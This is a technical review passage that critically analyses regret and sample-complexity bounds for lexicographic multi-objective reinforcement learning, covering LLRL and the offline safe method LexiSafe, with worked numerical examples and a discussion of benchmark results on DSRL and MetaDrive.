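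A regret bound implies a sample complexity bound. If the regret over $K$ episodes is at most $c\sqrt{K}$, the average shortfall is at most $c/\sqrt{K}$, so a policy drawn at random from those $K$ episodes has an expected shortfall of at most $e$ once $K \ge (c/e)^2$. *Linear Dynamics meets Linear MDPs* (2025) similarly derives a number of episodes from its regret bound.

Ties make finite guarantees harder for ranked objectives. *Lexicographic Multiarmed Bandit* (2019) studies bandits, problems in which each episode is a single choice. Because a learner can never be sure that a tie is exact, the paper allows near-ties and proves a regret bound of order $T^{2/3}$ after $T$ rounds. Ignoring constants, this bound is 10,000 after a million rounds, compared with 1,000 for a bound of order $\sqrt{T}$. If the learner knows the best attainable rewards in advance, its regret stops growing.

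### Exploring in stages

Xue and colleagues recover the rate of $\sqrt{K}$ by assuming a limit on how sharply the objectives conflict. In their setting, an episode lasts $H$ steps, there is no discounting, and each reward lies between 0 and 1. Each pair of state and action has $d$ known features $\phi(s,a)$, and the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in them:

$$r_{i,h}(s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top \theta_{i,h}, \qquad P_h(s' \mid s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top \mu_h(s')$$

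The agent has to learn $\theta$ and $\mu$. Any finite problem fits this form if every state-action pair has its own feature, so that $d$ is the number of states times the number of actions. In any problem of this form, every policy's Q-functions are also linear in the features, so the agent can estimate them by regression.

The algorithm, called LLRL, measures how little it knows about an action by

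$$u_h(s,a) = \sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top U_h^{-1}\, \phi(s,a)}, \qquad U_h = I + \sum_{\text{past episodes}} \phi\,\phi^\top$$

With one feature per pair, this uncertainty is $1/\sqrt{n+1}$ after $n$ tries. At each step the agent chooses an action as follows:

1. It starts with all actions as candidates and sets the stage $s$ to 1.
2. If every candidate's uncertainty is at most $1/\sqrt{K}$, it filters the candidates with $C = 1/\sqrt{K}$ and picks one of the survivors at random.
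3. Otherwise, if some candidate's uncertainty is above $2^{-s}$, it takes that action.
4. Otherwise, it filters the candidates with $C = 2^{-s}$, raises $s$ by one and returns to step 2.

In a table-based problem, the agent therefore first tries every action three times, then tries each remaining action up to 15 times, then up to 63 times, and so on. After each episode, it re-estimates all the Q-functions by least squares, working backwards from the last step.

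The filter goes through the objectives in order. For objective $i$ it keeps the actions whose estimates are within

$$(2 + 4\lambda + \dots + 4\lambda^{i-1})\,\beta C$$

of the best, where $\beta C$ is an upper limit on the error of any candidate's estimate. For the first objective the width is $2\beta C$, so a tied action always survives. This per-action tolerance shrinks in step with the error, which solves the problem of how fast to lower the tolerance in lexicographic Q-learning.

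The later filters are wider because a mistake on one objective can remove the right action on the next. In the table with X and Y, Y passed the safety filter and then eliminated X on the second objective. The parameter $\lambda$ limits how much any action can gain on a lower objective for each unit it loses on a higher one, compared with the lexicographically best action. For a single choice between B and C, $\lambda$ has to be at least $95/0.1 = 950$.

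Suppose the errors are still as large as 1. Both B and C pass the safety filter, which has a width of 2. If the designer sets $\lambda$ to 10, the task filter has a width of 42 and eliminates B, which is 95 behind. The agent then chooses C in every later episode and loses 0.1 of safety each time. With $\lambda = 950$, the task filter has a width of 3,802, so B remains available until the errors are small enough for the safety filter to eliminate C.

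The algorithm therefore still needs the break-even weight of the weighted sum, now as an input. Setting it too high is safer than setting it too low, but the agent learns more slowly. For example, A and B tie on safety and differ by 3 on the task. To separate them at $\lambda = 950$, the filter needs errors 1,901 times smaller than at $\lambda = 0$, which takes about 3.6 million times as many tries.

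### The regret bound in numbers

Theorem 1 of Xue and colleagues states that with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$, the regret on every objective satisfies

$$R_i(K) \le \tilde O\left(\Lambda_i \sqrt{d^2 H^4 K}\right), \qquad \Lambda_i = 1 + \lambda + \dots + \lambda^{i-1}$$

where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. The factor $\Lambda_i$ depends on the objective's rank:

| Objective | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 2$ | $\lambda = 10$ |
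|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3 | 7 | 111 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 5 | 31 | 11,111 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 10 | 1,023 | 1,111,111,111 |

The first objective's bound doesn't depend on $\lambda$, though the guarantee still requires $\lambda$ to be large enough. For the lower objectives, the number of episodes needed grows with $\Lambda_i^2$. At $\lambda = 950$, the second objective needs about 900,000 times as many episodes as the first. For bandits, *Beyond the Lower Bound* (2025) assumes a trade-off limit of the same kind as $\lambda$, and in *Efficient Online Lexicographic Generalized Low-Rank Matrix Bandits* (2026) the top objective's regret is also independent of the trade-off limit.

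A five-by-five grid with four moves and episodes of 20 steps has $d = 100$ and $H = 20$. Ignoring the hidden factors, the regret bound for the first objective is then $40{,}000\sqrt{K}$. Since the return is at most 20, regret can't exceed $20K$, and the bound improves on this only after 4 million episodes. It guarantees an average shortfall of at most 1 per episode after 1.6 billion.

The proof also gives the hidden factors, which raise these figures to about $8 \times 10^{15}$ and $5 \times 10^{18}$ episodes for two objectives and $\delta = 0.05$. By comparison, Tercan and Prabhu trained agents in small mazes for 4,000 episodes.

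Worst-case bounds are often far too pessimistic, and here this also affects the agent's behaviour because the algorithm uses $\beta$ to set its filters. The theorem sets $\beta = 3H\sqrt{d \log(2mkH/\delta)}$ in episode $k$, for $m$ objectives. In the grid, this keeps the safety filter in the start state wider than 20 until the agent has tried each of the four moves there 262,143 times. In a run of a million episodes, the agent would never discard a move, so it would explore throughout without regard to its rewards. Using the algorithm in practice would require a much smaller $\beta$, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

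Xue and colleagues report no experiments and note that computation grows with the square of the number of episodes. By their count, 1.6 billion episodes in the grid would take on the order of $10^{22}$ operations, or about 300 years at a trillion operations per second.

Theorem 2 covers problems that are only approximately linear. If the rewards and transition probabilities are within $\varepsilon$ of a linear model, the bound becomes

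$$R_i(K) \le \tilde O\left(\Lambda_i\left(\sqrt{d^2 H^4 K} + \varepsilon d H^2 K\right)\right)$$

The second term grows as fast as $K$, so more data can't remove it. With the dimensions of the grid example, it allows a loss of $40{,}000\,\varepsilon$ per episode, which exceeds the largest possible return unless $\varepsilon$ is below 0.0005. The designer must also know $\varepsilon$, because it appears in the formulas for $\beta$ and the filter widths.

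### Gaps in the regret proof

The assumption about trade-offs limits $\lambda$, and the proof also uses it to claim that the lexicographically optimal action is best *according to the agent's current estimate of what happens next*. Suppose a left-hand door leads to a room where one action earns 1 and another earns 0, while a right-hand door earns 0.6 at once. Going left is optimal, but as long as the agent picks the action that earns 0 in the room, going right looks better. Algorithms for a single reward must handle such cases, usually by giving uncertain actions a bonus, whereas this proof assumes they don't occur. Xue and colleagues leave open whether a comparable bound holds without the assumption.

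A second gap concerns $\beta$. The error bound is derived as if the next state's estimated value were a function fixed before the agent saw the data, but the agent fitted that function to the same data. The usual repair is to prove the bound for every function the agent might have fitted, which multiplies $\beta$ by roughly $\sqrt{d}$. The regret would then be of order $\sqrt{d^3H^4K}$, the same as in Jin and co-authors' 2020 result for a single reward, which Xue and colleagues claim to improve on. In the grid, reaching a given average shortfall would take a hundred times as many episodes.

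A simpler problem is that the regression uses the next action the agent took at the time, which may have been exploratory, while the proof assumes the action the current policy would take. Using the current policy's action in the regression would fix this.

Xue and colleagues describe their regret guarantee as the first for multi-objective reinforcement learning. This seems right only for ranked objectives, because an earlier paper, *Accommodating Picky Customers*, has a regret bound for an agent that receives changing weights. *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models* (2026) cites that earlier paper.

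### Learning from recorded data alone

When safety is the top priority, even small regret can mean accidents. Offline reinforcement learning avoids accidents during training by learning from a fixed record of what other drivers, operators or programs did. PSQD can learn this way in its adaptation stage.

The main difficulty is that the record shows the results only of actions that somebody took. If a network overestimates an action that nobody tried, an ordinary Q-learner will prefer it, and no new experience will correct the error. Offline methods therefore keep the learned policy close to the recorded behaviour $\pi_\beta$. Yang and colleagues state their problem as

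$$\max_\pi V_r^\pi \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c^\pi \le \kappa, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta) \le \varepsilon$$

where $V_r$ is the expected reward, $V_c$ the expected cost and $\kappa$ a cost limit fixed in advance.

LexiSafe-SC has a single cost and trains in two phases, the first to minimise cost and the second to maximise reward. LexiSafe-MC has a ranked list of costs, such as collisions before traffic violations. It minimises each cost in its own phase, then maximises reward in a last phase. All phases train the same policy network.

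The critics use implicit Q-learning, which consults only recorded actions. The Q-network learns to predict the immediate cost plus the discounted value $V_c(s')$ of the next state. The value network minimises a lopsided squared error,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\xi - \mathbf{1}(u<0)|\,u^2\,\big], \qquad u = Q_c(s,a) - V_c(s)$$

with $\xi = 0.7$. If half the recorded drivers brake in some state, at a cost of 0, and half swerve, at a cost of 10, the value network settles on 7 instead of the average of 5. For rewards this is sensible optimism, because a good policy will choose the better actions. For costs it is pessimism, which Yang and colleagues intend as protection against underestimating danger. The side effect is that a route through this state looks expensive even if the learned policy would always brake there.

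The policy then imitates the recorded actions, with more weight on the cheaper ones. Its loss in the cost phase is

$$\mathcal{L}_c(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\exp(-\beta_c A_c(s,a)) \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big]$$

where $A_c = Q_c - V_c$ is the cost advantage and $\beta_c$ is 1 in the listed settings. With costs of 0 and 10, the policy swerves about once in 22,000 visits. With costs of 0 and 1, it still swerves 27 per cent of the time. The scale of the cost therefore determines how strictly the first phase avoids it.

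### A weighted sum in the last phase

In the reward phase, LexiSafe weights each recorded action by

$$\exp\big(\beta_r A_r(s,a) - \lambda A_c(s,a)\big)$$

where $A_r$ is the reward advantage and $\lambda$ is now a Lagrange multiplier. (The printed loss lacks the minus sign that would make the policy imitate these actions instead of avoiding them.) This is a weighted sum of the two objectives. Suppose swerving costs 1 more than braking but earns 2 more in reward. The trained policy then swerves 88 per cent of the time if $\lambda$ is 0, half the time if it is 2, and 5 per cent of the time if it is 5.

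The formula doesn't refer to the policy from the first phase. If the network is flexible enough and the reward phase runs to convergence, the result is the same whether or not that policy was safe. Yang and colleagues recognise this danger, which they call catastrophic forgetting, and rely on $\lambda$ to prevent it.

The multiplier $\lambda$ should rise when the policy's cost exceeds $\kappa$. In the single-cost version, however, the program may estimate that cost from a random batch of the record, which measures the cost of the recorded behaviour instead. $\lambda$ then grows throughout training if the recorded drivers were reckless, even when the learned policy is safe, and falls to zero if they were careful, even when the learned policy is dangerous. The version with several costs averages the cost critic's values, but the critic also learns only from recorded actions. The learning rate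 of $\lambda$ and the length of training then act as hand-set weights, and Yang and colleagues say they tuned their settings manually.

Even a perfect implementation would not enforce strict priority. The second objective in the formal definition is to maximise reward among all policies with a cost of at most $\kappa$, regardless of the lowest cost found in the first phase. This problem is a constrained MDP, and the cost phase only provides a cautious starting point for solving it.

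### How much data LexiSafe needs

The bounds depend on how well the record covers the behaviour that the agent might learn. Let $d^\pi(s,a)$ be the share of discounted time that policy $\pi$ spends on a given pair of state and action. Yang and colleagues assume that, for every policy under consideration, some finite constant $C$ satisfies

$$d^\pi(s,a) \le C\, d^{\pi_\beta}(s,a)$$

If the safe action in some state makes up 1 per cent of the recorded choices there, a policy that visits the state equally often and always takes that action needs $C \ge 100$. If a safe manoeuvre takes ten such choices in a row, $C$ can be as large as $100^{10}$. If nobody ever performed the manoeuvre, as in a record of only reckless driving, no finite $C$ exists and the data can't support a guarantee of careful driving.

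They also assume that the critic networks can represent every true Q-function exactly. With probability at least $1-\varrho$, the policy from the cost phase then satisfies

$$J_c(\pi_{\text{safe}}) \le \kappa + O\left(\frac{c_{\max}\sqrt{C_{\text{safe}}}\,\sqrt{pL\log p + \log(1/\varrho)}}{(1-\gamma)^2\sqrt{N}}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of recorded steps, $c_{\max}$ the largest cost per step, and $p$ and $L$ are the network's numbers of parameters and layers. The bound on lost reward has the same form. To bring both errors below $e$, the agent needs

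$$N = \tilde O\left(\frac{pL}{(1-\gamma)^4 e^2}\,\max\{c_{\max}^2 C_{\text{safe}},\; r_{\max}^2 C_{\text{perf}}\}\right)$$

At the discount factor of 0.995 used in the experiments, $(1-\gamma)^{-4}$ is 1.6 billion. With 20,000 parameters, three layers, a coverage constant of 10, costs and rewards of at most 1 and an error of 1, the formula gives about $10^{15}$ steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, or about three million years of driving at ten steps a second. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may be loose for deep networks and that the coverage constants are hard to check.

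For a ranked list of costs, the safety term is multiplied by the number of phases. This factor is much milder than the powers of $\lambda$ in the regret bound, but the proof adds up the phases without accounting for how an error in one phase changes the set of policies left for the next.

A more basic problem is that the theorem bounds the cost of the policy after the first phase but the reward of the final policy. In the earlier example, training could end its first phase with B and its second with C. The theorem would be satisfied because B meets the safety condition and C meets the reward condition, but the agent would act on C, whose cost the theorem does not bound.

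The proof also assumes that a small average error implies a small largest error. If a critic is wrong by 1 on one recorded step in 10,000 and right on the rest, its root-mean-square error is only 0.01. Good coverage limits the average error under a new policy, but the error on that rare step is still 1. A safety guarantee most needs to hold on such rare steps, because accidents are usually rare in the recorded data.

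### Twelve benchmark tasks

Yang and colleagues tested LexiSafe-SC on data sets from DSRL, a benchmark for safe offline learning that also supplies a scoring method. The tasks come from two suites of simulated robots. In the five velocity tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, walking or swimming robots earn reward for moving forward and incur a cost for exceeding a speed limit. In Bullet-Safety-Gym, a ball, car, drone or four-legged robot either runs along a track or moves in a circle, and incurs a cost for leaving the safe area. The running tasks also have a speed limit.

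Of the five rivals, BC-Safe imitates only the safe recordings. COptiDICE reweights the recorded data to resemble what a better policy would produce, and CPQ penalises actions unlike the recorded ones. FISOR treats safety as a hard constraint. LSPC-O, from *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), learns a compressed description of safe behaviour and then looks for high reward within it. LSPC-O's four developers also worked on LexiSafe.

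Each cell shows the cost as a share of the limit, then the normalised reward. A method counts as safe if the first number is below 1.

| Task | BC-Safe | COptiDICE | CPQ | FISOR | LSPC-O | LexiSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwimmerVel | 1.07 / 0.51 | 7.58 / 0.63 | 2.66 / 0.13 | 0.00 / −0.04 | 0.14 / 0.44 | 0.92 / 0.51 |
| HopperVel | 0.67 / 0.36 | 1.51 / 0.13 | 2.11 / 0.14 | 0.32 / 0.17 | 0.00 / 0.69 | 0.50 / 0.70 |
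| HalfCheetahVel | 0.54 / 0.88 | 0.00 / 0.65 | 0.74 / 0.29 | 0.00 / 0.89 | 0.10 / 0.97 | 0.69 / 0.97 |
| Walker2dVel | 0.04 / 0.79 | 0.74 / 0.12 | 0.21 / 0.04 | 0.36 / 0.38 | 0.02 / 0.76 | 0.40 / 0.78 |
| AntVel | 0.29 / 0.98 | 3.28 / 1.00 | 0.00 / −1.01 | 0.00 / 0.89 | 0.45 / 0.98 | 0.73 / 0.98 |
| BallRun | 1.46 / 0.27 | 3.52 / 0.59 | 1.27 / 0.22 | 0.00 / 0.18 | 0.00 / 0.14 | 0.18 / 0.22 |
| CarRun | 0.22 / 0.94 | 0.00 / 0.87 | 1.79 / 0.95 | 0.04 / 0.73 | 0.13 / 0.97 | 0.85 / 0.98 |
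| AntRun | 1.09 / 0.65 | 0.94 / 0.61 | 0.02 / 0.03 | 0.00 / 0.45 | 0.45 / 0.44 | 0.60 / 0.65 |
| BallCircle | 0.65 / 0.52 | 2.61 / 0.70 | 0.76 / 0.64 | 0.00 / 0.34 | 0.01 / 0.47 | 0.61 / 0.71 |
| CarCircle | 0.84 / 0.50 | 3.14 / 0.49 | 0.33 / 0.71 | 0.03 / 0.40 | 0.04 / 0.72 | 0.58 / 0.71 |
| DroneCircle | 0.57 / 0.56 | 1.02 / 0.26 | 1.28 / −0.22 | 0.00 / 0.48 | 0.60 / 0.58 | 0.18 / 0.51 |
| AntCircle | 0.96 / 0.40 | 5.04 / 0.17 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.20 | 0.40 / 0.45 | 0.51 / 0.51 |

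LexiSafe stayed within the limit in all twelve tasks, as did FISOR and LSPC-O. Among the safe methods, LexiSafe earned the highest reward in seven tasks and tied for the highest in two. In the other three, it came just behind BC-Safe in Walker2dVel, just behind LSPC-O in CarCircle, and further behind both in DroneCircle.

Under strict priority, the method with the lowest cost should rank first, but LexiSafe's cost was higher than FISOR's in every task and higher than LSPC-O's in every task except DroneCircle. In HopperVel, LexiSafe used half its cost allowance and gained only 0.01 more reward than LSPC-O, which had no measurable cost. Over the five velocity tasks, LexiSafe averaged a reward of 0.79 and a cost of 0.65, compared with 0.77 and 0.15 for LSPC-O. These results would be expected from an algorithm that treats all costs below the limit as equally good, and Yang and colleagues state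 that the exact size of a cost below 1 doesn't matter for feasibility.

Each figure for LexiSafe is an average over 250 test runs from five trained agents. The results table doesn't include the spread, so an average cost of 0.92 in SwimmerVel may include agents or episodes well over the limit. The comparison also omits newer methods. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, reports high rewards on DSRL under tight cost limits. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, avoid Lagrange multipliers and report matching or beating the leading methods on standard offline benchmarks.

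### Crashes before speeding

Yang and colleagues tested LexiSafe-MC in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, with separate costs for crashing and speeding. They trained it under both possible rankings of the two costs. In both cases, the learning curves show the top-ranked cost falling first, then the other cost, and finally the reward rising while both costs stay within their limits. The ranking clearly controlled the order of learning, but it is less clear whether it also affected the final policy, because training ended with both limits met under either ranking.

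They also trained implicit Q-learning on a single weighted reward, with a weight of 1 on speeding and weights from 10 to 5,000 on crashes. None of these settings gave a satisfactory policy. The weight enters an exponential, so a few recorded steps may have dominated the training, which could explain why even a weight of 5,000 didn't prevent crashes. LexiSafe also uses a weighted sum, but its multiplier changes gradually. Training LexiSafe with the same multipliers but without its cost phases would be a fairer test of the ranking.
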